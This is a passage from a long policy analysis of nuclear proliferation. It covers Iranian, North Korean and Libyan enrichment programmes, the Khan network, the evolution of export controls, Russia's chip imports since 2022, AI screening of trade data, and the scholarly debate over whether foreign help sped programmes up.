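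Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA. Inspectors later returned to many of the sites that had not been attacked, but not to the bombed ones. In September 2025, six Security Council resolutions containing the UN sanctions that the 2015 agreement had suspended came back into force. *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025), by France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, describes the resolutions as again placing legally binding restrictions on Iran's nuclear programme.

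A second war broke out on 28 February 2026, and strikes again hit nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and on 9 September it voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. The council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China opposed the resolution and can veto any response. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) contrasts this with 2006, when a similar report led to a series of sanctions. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA said the strikes had made safe access to the sites "materially impossible". Iran's president said the country would accept inspections as part of a wider agreement, but indirect talks with the United States in September did not produce one.

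In mid-November 2026, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats believed it was in a network of tunnels that the 2025 strikes had targeted. The agency also could not account for Iran's highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. Its last estimate was 440.9 kilograms, for the day the bombing started, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in March that he believed a significant amount of the most enriched material was in the Isfahan tunnels.

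### What survives when the machines are gone

Libya's programme ended when it shipped its centrifuges to the United States, because nobody in Libya could make more. Iran's position after June 2025 was different because its engineers had spent more than 20 years making centrifuges, finding out why they failed and changing the design. Bombs can destroy what the engineers built, but their expertise will be lost only if they are killed or if the survivors scatter and stop practising.

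Iran Watch's panel, which met 20 months before the strikes, expected that Iran would probably rebuild within a few years or less after a single surgical attack, and that stopping it for longer would take repeated strikes over time. Attackers have now struck Iran's nuclear sites in two wars, so the panel's shorter estimate may no longer apply. Nobody outside Iran can test the forecast while inspectors are shut out of the sites.

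Some of what Iran lost is harder to replace than knowledge, because workshops need machine tools, special metals and other supplies. Iran was still buying some of these abroad when the IAEA traced its purchases. The restored UN sanctions target a programme that may again need imports it had stopped needing. Their effect depends on how far Iranian industry had replaced foreign suppliers by 2025, and on whether Russia and China, which dispute the legal basis for the pressure on Iran, enforce the sanctions.

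If Iran can recover its missing uranium, a small plant would be enough to finish enriching it, and a small plant is easier to build and to hide. Most of the enrichment is already done, after years of work by machines that no longer exist.

### Missiles for centrifuges

North Korea began with plutonium, mostly on its own. It built a reactor at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang, from published information about a 1950s British design, and started separating plutonium in 1989. In October 1994 it agreed to freeze this work in return for fuel oil and power reactors. According to Braun and Chyba, the CIA estimated that North Korea had by then extracted enough plutonium for at least two weapons. Enriching uranium offered a way to keep producing weapons material during the freeze.

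Pakistan wanted a longer-range missile and had the centrifuge technology North Korea needed. The two countries began cooperating on missiles in 1992 or 1993, and in April 1998 Pakistan tested the Ghauri, its version of the North Korean Nodong. In exchange, Khan's laboratory supplied centrifuges and drawings. Laufer dates the first nuclear transfers to around 1997 but calls the dates highly uncertain. Pakistan was running short of foreign currency in 1996, which would have made a swap more attractive than a purchase.

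Pakistani officials denied the nuclear side of the trade until April 2004, when they released parts of a confession by Khan. Who approved the trade is still disputed. Khan said that General Jehangir Karamat, then the army chief, knew about it, and according to several reports, Karamat secretly visited Pyongyang in December 1997. Karamat denied the visit and any knowledge of the trade, and President Musharraf denied that the government had known.

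Other evidence suggests that the army was involved in the nuclear transfers. Khan made at least 13 trips to North Korea, and military officers from his laboratory went with him. Programmes under the defence ministry were exempt from the usual export controls, so those officers could have helped get the nuclear goods out. But the missile deal was a state project, and it explains the trips and the officers equally well. In 2003 the US State Department imposed sanctions on Khan's laboratory over missiles and said it lacked enough evidence to do so over nuclear transfers. The army almost certainly approved the purchase of missiles. It is plausible but unproven that its leaders knew centrifuges were part of the exchange.

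Braun and Chyba used this trade as their leading example of "proliferation rings", groups of developing states that supply one another with weapons technology. Each member can save time and money by specialising in what it does well and getting the rest from the others. They warned that export controls would eventually become irrelevant if such states developed their own manufacturing and no longer needed suppliers in the industrialised world.

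In 2004 the proliferation rings still relied heavily on outside suppliers. North Korea had a Pakistani design but ordered British metal tubes through a German company. Iran had been buying metals and vacuum equipment abroad, and Libya's order relied on European engineers. Export controls could still stop purchases like these, but they could do little to stop two governments outside the controls from exchanging designs and finished machines. Braun and Chyba's warning fits North Korea better today than it did in 2004, because North Korea appears to have moved from copying imported machines to mass-producing them.

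### North Korea's tubes and plants

North Korea based its programme on the P-2, a better centrifuge than the P-1 with which Khan's other customers, Iran and Libya, had started. It then tried to buy aluminium tubes for about 4,000 centrifuges. The tubes' dimensions showed what they were for, and in April 2003 the authorities stopped a shipment on its way through Egypt. The freight papers named an aircraft manufacturer in China as the buyer. Braun and Chyba counted this as a success for export controls, but noted that North Korea had already made substantial progress. Montgomery thinks the order was a key piece of intelligence that governments could have used better.

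He believes that North Korea was probably making its own P-2 parts by 2009, about 12 years after the first transfers. In 2010 it showed a centrifuge plant at Yongbyon to Siegfried Hecker, an American nuclear scientist, but it may have had another plant well before then. *A New Enrichment Plant at Yongbyon* (Lewis and Lair, 2025) dates the completion of a building at Kangson, near Pyongyang, to 2003 and estimates that it holds 3,936 centrifuges, close to the number North Korea had sought tubes for. The match may be a coincidence, and the building's completion date does not show when the centrifuges were installed.

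By then North Korea had already become a nuclear power by another route. The first weapon it tested, in October 2006, used plutonium, and Montgomery concludes that Khan's network did not materially speed up that test. The purchase did help the plutonium programme indirectly, because the discovery of the enrichment programme helped to end the 1994 freeze on plutonium production. The freeze collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium, and North Korea restarted its reactor in March 2003, although it probably already had enough plutonium for a test.

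Enrichment has since let North Korea build a larger arsenal. On 3 June 2026 its leader, Kim Jong Un, visited a new plant and said that capacity for making weapons material had more than doubled in five years. Davenport (2026), in *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility*, cites a Federation of American Scientists estimate of about 60 warheads. The IAEA matched photographs of the visit to a new two-storey building at Yongbyon with room for 28 cascades. It also saw signs that an annex at Kangson had been operating since January, according to Reuters' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026). In November Grossi also reported an extension to the original Yongbyon plant. ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026) reports that South Korea's unification minister said the year before that four enrichment sites were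 working.

These assessments come from photographs and satellite images, because North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2009. Estimates of the number of centrifuges in the new plant differ by a factor of two. One expert cited in 38 North's *North Korea’s Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles* (2026) estimates about 4,600. VERTIC, a London organisation that studies how to verify treaties, estimates about 9,184, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Jaewoo Shin for VERTIC*. Both accept that the plant has 28 cascades but disagree on how many centrifuges each contains.

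Lewis and Lair estimated in 2025 that the North Korean enrichment plants then complete could together produce about 232 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year. VERTIC's estimate, which includes the new plant, is about 375 kilograms a year, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026). Both figures assume that every plant runs at full capacity.

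Analysts can make such estimates partly because they know which machine North Korea bought. VERTIC's *Understanding North Korean Uranium Enrichment* found that the centrifuges in official photographs still looked like the P-2's European ancestor and matched Hecker's 2010 description. Lewis and Lair noticed that the first halls at Yongbyon are also almost exactly as long as the original halls at Kahuta in Pakistan. North Korea may have improved the machines' internal parts, and its state media claimed that the newest plant uses more sophisticated technology. The visible evidence suggests that while Iran was replacing a bad design in its later years, North Korea was mainly making many more copies of a good design it already had.

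### Why Libya did not manage the same

Khan said that the Iranians and the Libyans "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how". He was right about both at first, but Iran later acquired what it lacked.

| | Libya | Iran | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Too few; tested single machines | Three researchers until 1993, more from 1997 | Had already built a reactor and separated plutonium |
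| Industry | No source of rotors, no working conversion plant | Military workshops and a working conversion plant | Made missiles that other states wanted |
| Time from first delivery to first known cascade | None in about 13 years | 16 years | About 13 years at most |
| Motive | Open to bargaining | Kept the option of a weapon | Sought weapons directly |

Time explains more of the difference between Iran and Libya than it might seem to. Libya gave up without a cascade about 13 years after its first centrifuge parts arrived. Iran had no cascade either in 2000, 13 years after its own first delivery, but it continued and had its first small one running three years later.

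Iran and Libya did not clearly differ in their skill with single centrifuges. Libya needed about 40 months to test one of those it received in 1997. Iran needed three to five years after the deliveries of 1994–1996 to do the same, though it was also trying to make its own. Iran succeeded soon after it added staff and brought in a university, which suggests that engineers mattered but doesn't show that Iran's were better than Libya's.

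Iran and Libya differed most in what their industries could make. When the network sent Iran bad parts, Iranian workshops could try to make better ones, and after years of failures they did. Libya could only complain and wait for replacements. The contrast is even clearer in uranium hexafluoride production. Both countries bought conversion technology from abroad, but Iran's plant produced about 266 tonnes between March 2004 and November 2007, while Libya never made any in quantity and owned only the two tonnes it had bought. North Korea resembled Iran in this respect, since it could already build reactors and missiles when it acquired centrifuges.

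Motive explains the results much less well than ability does. Iran assigned three people to centrifuges for six years and paid $3 million for two containers of machines. Libya spent at least $100 million and ordered 10,000 centrifuges. If spending reflects determination, and determination had decided the results, Libya should have done better than Iran. Motive better explains what each state did with its ability. Iran Watch's panel described Iran as hedging, which means staying close to a weapon without building one, and thought North Korea may always have intended to build one because it feared invasion.

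North Korea also had a deterrent that Iran lacked. The panel found that the United States effectively ruled out attacking North Korea early on, because its artillery could devastate Seoul and it already had plutonium. Its plutonium programme, which it had largely built itself, therefore helped to protect the enrichment programme it had bought. In 2025, Israeli and American aircraft bombed the plants that Iran had spent almost 40 years learning to build.

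## Export controls after each exposure, 1974–2026

Governments have usually rewritten their export rules after finding out what a buyer already had. They did so after India's nuclear test in 1974, the inspections in Iraq in 1991 and the exposure of the Khan network in 2003 and 2004, each of which revealed a gap in the rules. Supply was an obvious place to intervene. In *Future World of Illicit Nuclear Trade*, Albright, Stricker and Wood (2013) counted roughly two dozen countries that had pursued or obtained nuclear weapons in the previous fifty years, and found that foreign supplies had been important to almost all of them.

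| Instrument | Who takes part | What it requires | Gap it addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group trigger list, 1970s | Member governments, voluntarily | Export nuclear equipment only under IAEA safeguards | Exporters outside the treaty |
| Dual-use list, 1992 | The same governments | License listed goods that also have civilian uses | Industrial equipment of the kind Iraq bought |
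| Proliferation Security Initiative, 2003 | Governments that volunteer | Stop and search suspect cargo under existing laws | Goods already on their way |
| Resolution 1540, April 2004 | Every UN member, as a legal duty | Pass and enforce controls, and report on them | Private traders in countries with weak laws |
| Catch-all rule, May 2004 | Nuclear Suppliers Group members | License any item that may be for a nuclear explosive | Goods just outside the lists |

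### India's test and the first lists

The Non-Proliferation Treaty already barred members from supplying states without nuclear weapons with nuclear material, or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce it, unless IAEA safeguards covered the material. The treaty does not list this equipment. Fifteen supplier states met informally in Vienna between 1971 and 1974 under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). They drew up the first such list, known as the trigger list.

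India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had sold it, using heavy water from the United States. Neither India nor France, a leading exporter, had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and France had also stayed out of the exporters' meetings in Vienna. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, told Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards were also "lousy". He chose a quiet meeting of the most advanced nuclear exporters over a large public conference. The National Security Archive published the papers in *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative*. In its first proposal, the United States asked for "special restraints" on enrichment and reprocessing technology, which the treaty allows members to sell under safeguards.

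The Nuclear Suppliers Group grew out of that meeting. A small group could agree fairly quickly, but its rules did not apply to nonmembers and do not legally bind members. In January 2001 Russia sent nuclear fuel to India although 32 of the 34 members had objected, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*.

### Iraq and the goods with two uses

The early lists left out dual-use goods, so Pakistan could order inverters in Britain without a licence. The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not fix this until inspectors found out how much Iraq had done with dual-use imports. Members adopted a second list, with 67 categories of such goods, in Warsaw in 1992, according to *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit.

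At the same meeting, members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to supply nuclear goods only to states that accept IAEA safeguards on all their present and future nuclear material. The rule shut out India, Pakistan and Israel, which had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it would not have stopped Iraq, which had accepted such safeguards and then cheated. In 2008 the group, which had been set up in response to India's nuclear test, followed the United States in exempting India, as the Carnegie Endowment recounts. Under the *India NSG Exemption* (2008), members may sell India dual-use goods and trigger-list items for its safeguarded civilian plants.

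Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group also notify each other when they deny an export, and the others should then refuse identical or similar orders, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*. This rule addresses an old objection to refusing a sale, that a competitor will take the order.

A careful buyer can also exploit a control list by ordering something just outside it. Catch-all controls address this by regulating items according to their expected use, whether or not they are listed. The United States and several European countries introduced such controls in the 1990s, and in 2004 the Nuclear Suppliers Group asked all its members to do so. According to the group's own history, members' laws should require an authorisation for unlisted items that are or may be intended for use in connection with a "nuclear explosive activity".

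A catch-all rule depends largely on what the exporter knows or suspects. In 1976 a Dutch official expected steel traders to recognise a possible nuclear use and apply for a licence. A catch-all rule makes that a legal duty, but it doesn't make the use easier to recognise. Staff at the Malaysian factory that worked for Khan, for example, thought they were making parts for the oil and gas industry.

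### Khan's network, ships and transit states

President George W. Bush launched the Proliferation Security Initiative in May 2003, before the Khan network became public. Its participants promise to stop and search suspect cargoes using legal powers they already have. Five months before the launch, Spanish forces had boarded a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen, and the United States had let it go because it had no legal ground for keeping the cargo. The initiative did not create that legal ground, but it led governments to regularly plan and practise such operations together and showed them which partners to contact.

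The seizure of the *BBC China* that October was the kind of operation the initiative was meant for. But the seizure depended on information from informants in Khan's network, and a promise to search ships is of little use without such information.

Khan's suppliers were private businessmen who had moved work to countries outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In April 2004, Security Council Resolution 1540 addressed this problem more directly by requiring every state to adopt and enforce measures against the spread of weapons of mass destruction, their means of delivery and related materials, and to report on its trade controls.

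Malaysia was slow to adopt the export controls that UN Security Council Resolution 1540 required. According to Stephanie Lieggi, a researcher at the James Martin Center, the report Malaysia submitted in 2004 showed that its export laws were primarily "based on economic reasons" and that it had no comprehensive controls on weapons-related goods. Malaysia nevertheless told the UN that it needed no help. Many governments in Southeast Asia regarded the resolution as an unfunded mandate. From August 2008, American prosecutors brought or concluded at least six cases involving US military technology that had passed through Malaysia.

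Malaysia passed a Strategic Trade Act in April 2010, just before a nuclear security summit in Washington and more than six years after the *BBC China* seizure. The act covers exports, brokers and goods passing through Malaysian ports, and carries prison terms of at least five years. Lieggi expected enforcement to remain difficult because Malaysia's economy depends on high-tech exports, and officials would be reluctant to block a shipment without clear proof that it was meant for weapons.

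The resolution can make a government police its traders, but it is no remedy when the government is the seller. Daniel Salisbury, writing for RUSI, notes that North Korea helped Syria build a reactor, which Israel bombed during construction in 2007. He thinks North Korea could yet run an export network of its own. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening UNSCR 1540*, more countries in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia are also planning nuclear power, which adds to the risk where export controls are underdeveloped.

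### Prevented, delayed, moved or revealed

The physicist R. Scott Kemp thinks governments rely far too much on restricting access to technology, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). Whether he is right depends partly on what a control is supposed to achieve. A control may prevent a purchase, delay it, push the buyer to another supplier or a lesser substitute, or reveal who is buying.

Prevention is the hardest effect of export controls to observe, since a state that gives up before ordering anything leaves little evidence. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller argued that the threat of sanctions mainly works on states that depend on the country making it, and that those states tend not to start a weapons programme. Sanctions are then imposed on the states least likely to yield, so they look ineffective. The same selection may affect export controls,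 which is a reason not to judge them only by the states that defied them, though we cannot infer from this how many others gave up.

The evidence on single purchases is better. Suppliers cancelled Iran's order for tens of thousands of magnets, and the authorities stopped North Korea's aluminium tubes in Egypt. Both states have since built large enrichment plants, so blocking a purchase does not always keep the buyer from gaining the capability.

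The political scientist Lisa Langdon Koch argued in a 2019 article in *Security Studies* that controls that do not stop a weapons programme can still slow it. Her later work treats a programme as a series of decisions to speed up or reverse, which leaders make as resources and threats change. On that view, delay matters because it gives leaders more chances to change their minds. Libya's programme lasted long enough for its government to decide that it preferred an end to sanctions over continuing the programme.

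The delay caused by export controls is hard to measure. Comparing programmes before and after the controls would mislead if the later buyers were also poorer and had less industry, which would have slowed them anyway. For Pakistan, the surviving forecasts are consistent with anything from no delay to about two years. Iraq's delay is clearer but small. It lost a few months over a German export licence, which would not have mattered much if it had not then invaded Kuwait.

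Traffickers' moves from one country to another are easy to document. According to Lieggi, they made more use of Malaysian ports after the United Arab Emirates, under American pressure, tightened its controls on goods in transit. Iranian buyers in particular sent goods through Malaysia so that the original supplier would not suspect their destination. Albright and colleagues explain that a network can use trading companies in third countries and complicated payments to turn almost any country into a "turntable" for its goods. They also expected manufacturers in emerging economies to become new suppliers. *A Resilience Framework for Understanding Illicit Nuclear Procurement Networks*, an article in *Strategic Trade Review*, argues that policymakers react to new smuggling methods because they have not studied what drives networks to adapt.

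Moving a purchase can still hurt the buyer. A new route adds middlemen who want to be paid, and the substitute may be worse.

A control can also reveal a buyer by forcing it to apply for a licence or hide. Albright and colleagues recommend that governments keep watch lists of key goods, because an unusual combination of orders can reveal a programme when no single order would. A company that reports a strange enquiry may also allow the police to set up a sting. Khan's customers had parts in common, and Montgomery credits the resulting warning signs with leading to better monitoring and tighter export rules. Iraq's electromagnetic programme, which needed few licensed goods, gave foreign officials much less warning.

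Officials who block the first suspicious order may lose the chance to find out who placed it, but if they wait, the goods may get through. American and British intelligence watched Khan's network for years before they acted, and in that time the network delivered many parts to Libya.

### Russia's chips since 2022

The largest recent test of export controls involves ordinary electronics. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, a coalition led by the European Union, the United States, Britain and Japan restricted exports of 50 types of goods that Russia needs for its weapons, from microchips to machine tools. Russia is a far more capable buyer than Libya or Iraq, with a large arms industry and many engineers, but it cannot make many of the chips in its missiles and drones.

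For *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) of the KSE Institute in Kyiv added up the sales to Russia that its trading partners reported, because Russia no longer publishes detailed trade figures. They found that the value of Russia's imports of common high-priority (CHP) goods was down by more than half for an extended period, even though its need for them had grown. Direct sales from the coalition almost disappeared, and China's share rose from 25–30% before the war to 75–85%.

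*Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) found that countries outside the coalition had fully made up the lost trade in two thirds of strategic products. That figure counts products, and from a different list, so it does not necessarily contradict the fall in total imports. If the remaining third includes the most valuable goods, total imports can fall a long way while most products recover.

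Risinger and Hilgenstock also found that by 2025 Russia was paying China about four times what China's other customers paid. Across all Russia's purchases, however, the premium over the world market price was below 50% for most of the war, and it appears to have fallen recently. Both figures can be right if China sells cheaply to everyone else and charges Russia something closer to the world price. Or Russia may be buying better goods than other customers within the same customs category. Russia was already paying China a premium in 2021, before the controls.

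Some of the goods Russia imports from China were made elsewhere. Albright and Faragasso, in *Russian Company Elmak Procures High Priority Items for Russia's War Efforts*, traced more than $5 million of Western electronics to one Russian trading company, almost all of it through China. Over 90% of the items were in the most sensitive category. Hong Kong has taken over the coalition's former sales of two important types of chip, which Risinger and Hilgenstock think may mean that the chips are still made in coalition countries but take a longer route.

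Researchers found little evidence of large-scale rerouting through Russia's customs union with its neighbours. Most of the rerouting they did find went through Kazakhstan, and network equipment accounted for nearly all the increase in one category. Scheckenhofer et al. (2025) found that after the war began, three countries outside that union, Georgia, Moldova and Uzbekistan, were 8 percentage points more likely than neutral countries to re-export military goods to Russia. This measures how often such trade occurs, and the amounts may still be small. Governments kept finding new routes to close. In February 2026 a proposed European sanctions package included a ban on some dual-use exports to Kyrgyzstan, where companies had allegedly resold machine tools and electronics, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026).

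All these figures have gaps. The United Arab Emirates, a suspected transit point, is missing from Risinger and Hilgenstock's data, and Hong Kong's reports are incomplete. Sellers who fear sanctions also have a reason to hide their trade. The researchers nevertheless believe their data cover 97 to 98% of Russia's imports.

The controls have reduced Russia's purchases and made some of them more expensive, but the trade data can't show how many missiles Russia would have built without the controls. Much of the trade before 2022 served civilian industry, and a government at war can send scarce chips to its missile factories first. Ukrainian authorities still regularly find controlled Western components in Russian weapons.

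Controls on chips have one advantage over controls on a centrifuge plant, because every missile needs new chips, just as every batch of Iraqi chemical agent needed new precursors. Russia must therefore keep finding suppliers for as long as it keeps firing missiles, whereas a state that has learned to build centrifuges can do without most of its foreign suppliers.

### Which goods are worth controlling

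Russia's experience with export controls varies widely by good. A good is an effective chokepoint if few suppliers sell it, it has no substitute, the buyer cannot easily make it, and officials can recognise it in trade.

A buyer needs only one supplier to accept its order, so having more suppliers to ask improves its chances. Suppose, for illustration, that each supplier independently refuses a suspicious order with probability 0.9. The chance that all of them refuse is 90% with one supplier, 73% with three (0.9³) and 35% with ten. The suppliers' group's rule on sharing denials helps because it makes the refusals depend on each other. If every supplier follows the first one's decision, the chance of refusal is 90% however many there are. The rule only helps among suppliers that belong to the group.

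Three of the categories that the coalition controls show how the tests can diverge.

| Goods | Few suppliers | No adequate substitute | Hard to make at home | Recognisable in trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processors and other microchips | Few makers, many resellers | Largely true | Yes | No |
| Computer-controlled machine tools | No longer | No | Probably | Fairly |
| Power converters | No | No | No | No |

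Microchips are the goods best suited to export controls. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Chinese Export of Restricted High Priority Battlefield Items to Russia* describes the top category as items that Russia cannot make and that few companies produce. China has not replaced the coalition's former sales of processors as it has with other goods, which suggests that Russia still wants the coalition's processors. But chips are hard to control because they are small and common and pass through many intermediaries before they end up in a missile. Controls on AI chips have the same weakness. *Drawing Lessons for Nuclear Export Controls and Safeguards*, a paper on the foreign parts in drones used in Ukraine, identifies resale markets as an especially hard problem.

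Machine tools are the only category in which Russia's imports have grown since the controls began. They had looked like a strong chokepoint in 2021, when Russia bought the overwhelming majority from coalition countries, which include the world's best makers. They are also large, and buyers often need the manufacturer's help to install and repair them, so a seller has some chance of learning where they are. Chinese makers filled the gap left by coalition suppliers, at a premium near 300%. Their machines may be less precise, but they are evidently good enough for Russia to keep paying for them.

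Power converters meet none of the conditions for effective export control. The customs category includes inverters, which Britain tried to withhold from Pakistan in 1978 and Pakistan soon learned to copy. In 2021 Russia bought goods in this category about equally from China and the coalition. By 2025 China accounted for 95% of reported sales to Russia.

A high score on three tests doesn't make up for failing the fourth. For example, if an adequate substitute is on sale elsewhere, it hardly matters how few companies make the original. The scores also change over time, as they did for machine tools, and depend on the buyer. A country with Libya's industry might be unable to build a weapon without a part that Russia can make or do without.

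### Can AI find the suspicious orders?

Controlled goods are hard to identify in trade data because customs officers and export licensing officials use different codes. A controlled item may be classified under any of several customs codes, and one code may include many controlled and uncontrolled items, as WCO News, the World Customs Organization's magazine, explains. Customs descriptions also rarely contain the technical details that determine whether an item needs a licence.

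In a 2021 pilot by the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Center for Advanced Defense Studies, a machine-learning model searched millions of trade records for unusual shipments and found previously unknown companies that posed a nuclear risk, according to NTI's *Machine Learning Boosts Capacity to Expose Illicit Nuclear Trade, New Study Finds*. Human experts checked what it flagged, and the US Commerce Department added four of the entities to its list, as Physics Today's *New tools are proposed to prevent nuclear proliferation* reports. The pilot still provides better evidence than most later tests because somebody confirmed its results.

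SIPRI (2025), a Stockholm research institute, reported that by December 2025 states were increasingly exploring AI for controls on dual-use goods. That month Ramli (2025), in *Pattern Recognition of Ozone-Depleting Substance Exports in Global Trade Data*, applied several methods to 100,000 records of another kind of restricted trade. The software grouped shipments by value and weight, looked for odd prices and vague descriptions, and marked 1,288 shipments as high priority. This gives inspectors far fewer records to examine, but the software had no known cases of smuggling to learn from. Unless someone checks the shipments, nobody can say how many were illegal or how many illegal ones it missed.

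Language models have done well at the narrower job of comparing customers' names and addresses with those on sanctions lists. In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025) tested four families of models against the usual software, which looks for similar spellings. On average, the models produced 92% fewer false alarms and detected 11% more true matches, but they were more than 10,000 times slower. Smaller models performed about as well as large ones.

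Fewer false alarms would matter a great deal in trade data, where illicit shipments are rare. If 100 shipments in a million are illicit, a tool that catches 90 of them but also flags 1% of the innocent ones will raise about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in 100 will point to an illicit shipment. If false alarms fell by 92%, about one in ten would. However, Allen and Hatfield did not test trade data, and matching names would not catch a new front company that is on no list.

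In 2026 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, tested an AI model on a task that licensing officials do. For *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 a few items and asked which entry on the US control list covered each one. The model, which could look up the regulations, combined rules from different sections correctly, converted units, and identified an Nvidia AI board from a photograph alone.

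The model also relied on hints. One answer included the observation that the figures in the description matched the thresholds in a particular rule, a match that a real exporter's data sheet would not make so obvious. The institute called the results promising but wanted tests on realistic documents and unusual items. Its standard allows no errors, and checking a classification takes as much work as making one, so a model slightly less reliable than a licensing officer saves no labour.

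Even a perfect classifier could only identify an item, and Khan's suppliers lied about where goods were going and what they were for. A tool that looks for unusual patterns is more likely to detect such lies, but only where records exist. The United Arab Emirates and Hong Kong have not fully reported some of the records on Russia's imports that are most worth screening.

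## Did buying speed the buyers up? The dispute since 2005

Export controls make sense only if a blocked purchase sets the buyer back. Braun and Chyba assumed this in 2004, when they warned that developing states were starting to arm one another. In 2005, Montgomery replied in the same journal that a state without the tacit knowledge that comes from long experience will struggle to use what it receives. Some scholars have since argued that foreign help made states several times more likely to get the bomb, and others that most states never needed help. Montgomery now argues that A.Q. Khan's network slowed its customers down.

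### What it took to copy a bomb

Much of the case for tacit knowledge comes from two Edinburgh researchers, MacKenzie and Spinardi, who collected weapon designers' recollections for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). The designers they interviewed at Los Alamos and Livermore, the two American design laboratories, insisted that computer simulations had not replaced human judgement. The United States had only a few dozen fully experienced designers. According to Dennis, it takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into one.

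The history of copying supports the designers' view. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet designers took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Mackenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* recounts that Britain also took longer than the Americans had, although some British scientists had worked on the American project.

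The Soviet figure overstates how hard the design was to copy, because the country also had to build a plutonium industry after a devastating war. Dennis's example of Livermore avoids that complication, but it doesn't show how hard copying is either, because the laboratory was attempting new designs. Its first two tests failed even though its staff had access to everything Los Alamos had written down when Livermore opened in 1952. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves accept that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device fairly quickly.

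A gap in tacit knowledge also does not always set a program back much. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, describes how Iranian engineers could not at first explain why many of their centrifuges were destroying themselves. They lost a number of machines and probably some weeks of work before they found the cause, a careless habit on the assembly floor. The delay was a small part of the 16 years Iran took to run a cascade.

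Carrigan also found that successful programmes almost never recruited foreigners for important work. They sent their own scientists abroad, often as part of a civilian energy programme, and brought them home to teach others. Five South African laboratory heads trained at Argonne, an American national laboratory, and at least one of them later ran South Africa's Atomic Energy Board. Carrigan includes Iraq in this pattern, but it fits only partly because it also hired German centrifuge specialists.

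### Kroenig's count of state transfers

Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) was the first statistical test of whether foreign help spreads nuclear weapons. He expected that it would, because a supplier can provide a working design, pass on its engineers' experience, reduce the cost, and help the recipient finish before other governments can react.

He built a dataset with one observation per country per year from 1945 to 2000. A country counted as having received "sensitive nuclear assistance" once a capable state had helped it design or build a weapon, given it a significant amount of weapons-grade material, or helped it build an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Missiles, research reactors and power reactors did not count. Kroenig required two sources for each case and found 12 recipients. Counting each supplier separately gives 14 transfers, which matches the "at least fourteen" between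 1958 and 2002 that Montgomery cites from Kroenig's later book.

Kroenig then used a Cox proportional-hazards model, which estimates how much a factor multiplies the chance that a country without nuclear weapons will acquire them in a given year. After allowing for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, type of government and trade, the coefficient for sensitive assistance was 2.093, which gives a multiplier of 8.1 (*e*<sup>2.093</sup>).

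He repeated the analysis for countries that had weapons programmes and for a matched sample, in which he paired observations of recipients with the most similar observations of countries that had received no help. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals calculated from his standard errors.

| Comparison | Countries | Multiplier for recipients | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries | 156 | 8.1 | 2.3 to 28 |
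| Countries with weapons programmes | 18 | 4.4 | 1.1 to 17 |
| Matched sample | 48 | 12.8 | 1.7 to 96 |

All three results point in the same direction, but the ranges are so wide that the size of the effect is largely unknown. Only nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in the period, and only three of those, China, Israel and Pakistan, had received sensitive assistance. Kroenig reports in a footnote that the result holds if he drops any one of the three but loses statistical significance if he drops any two. He finds this unsurprising, since dropping two leaves only one recipient that acquired weapons. That is fair, but it also means the finding depends on three cases.

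A government was the supplier in all three cases. The Soviet Union trained Chinese technicians and supplied key components for two plants. France built Israel a reactor and a reprocessing plant, trained its scientists and let Israelis observe French weapon tests. In 1958 Israel had little more than an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor, and by 1967 it could assemble a weapon. Israel's progress is the best evidence that foreign help can speed up a programme, but Israel received far more help than any middleman offered.

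Pakistan is a less clear case. Kroenig believes it would have had great difficulty producing a weapon design without the Chinese one. Dennis thinks the gift of a design and enough uranium for two bombs had minimal effect on Pakistan's speed, because its engineers still had to learn how to build the weapon. By Kroenig's own dates, Pakistan assembled its first weapon in 1990, about eight years after it reportedly received the uranium, which lends Dennis some support.

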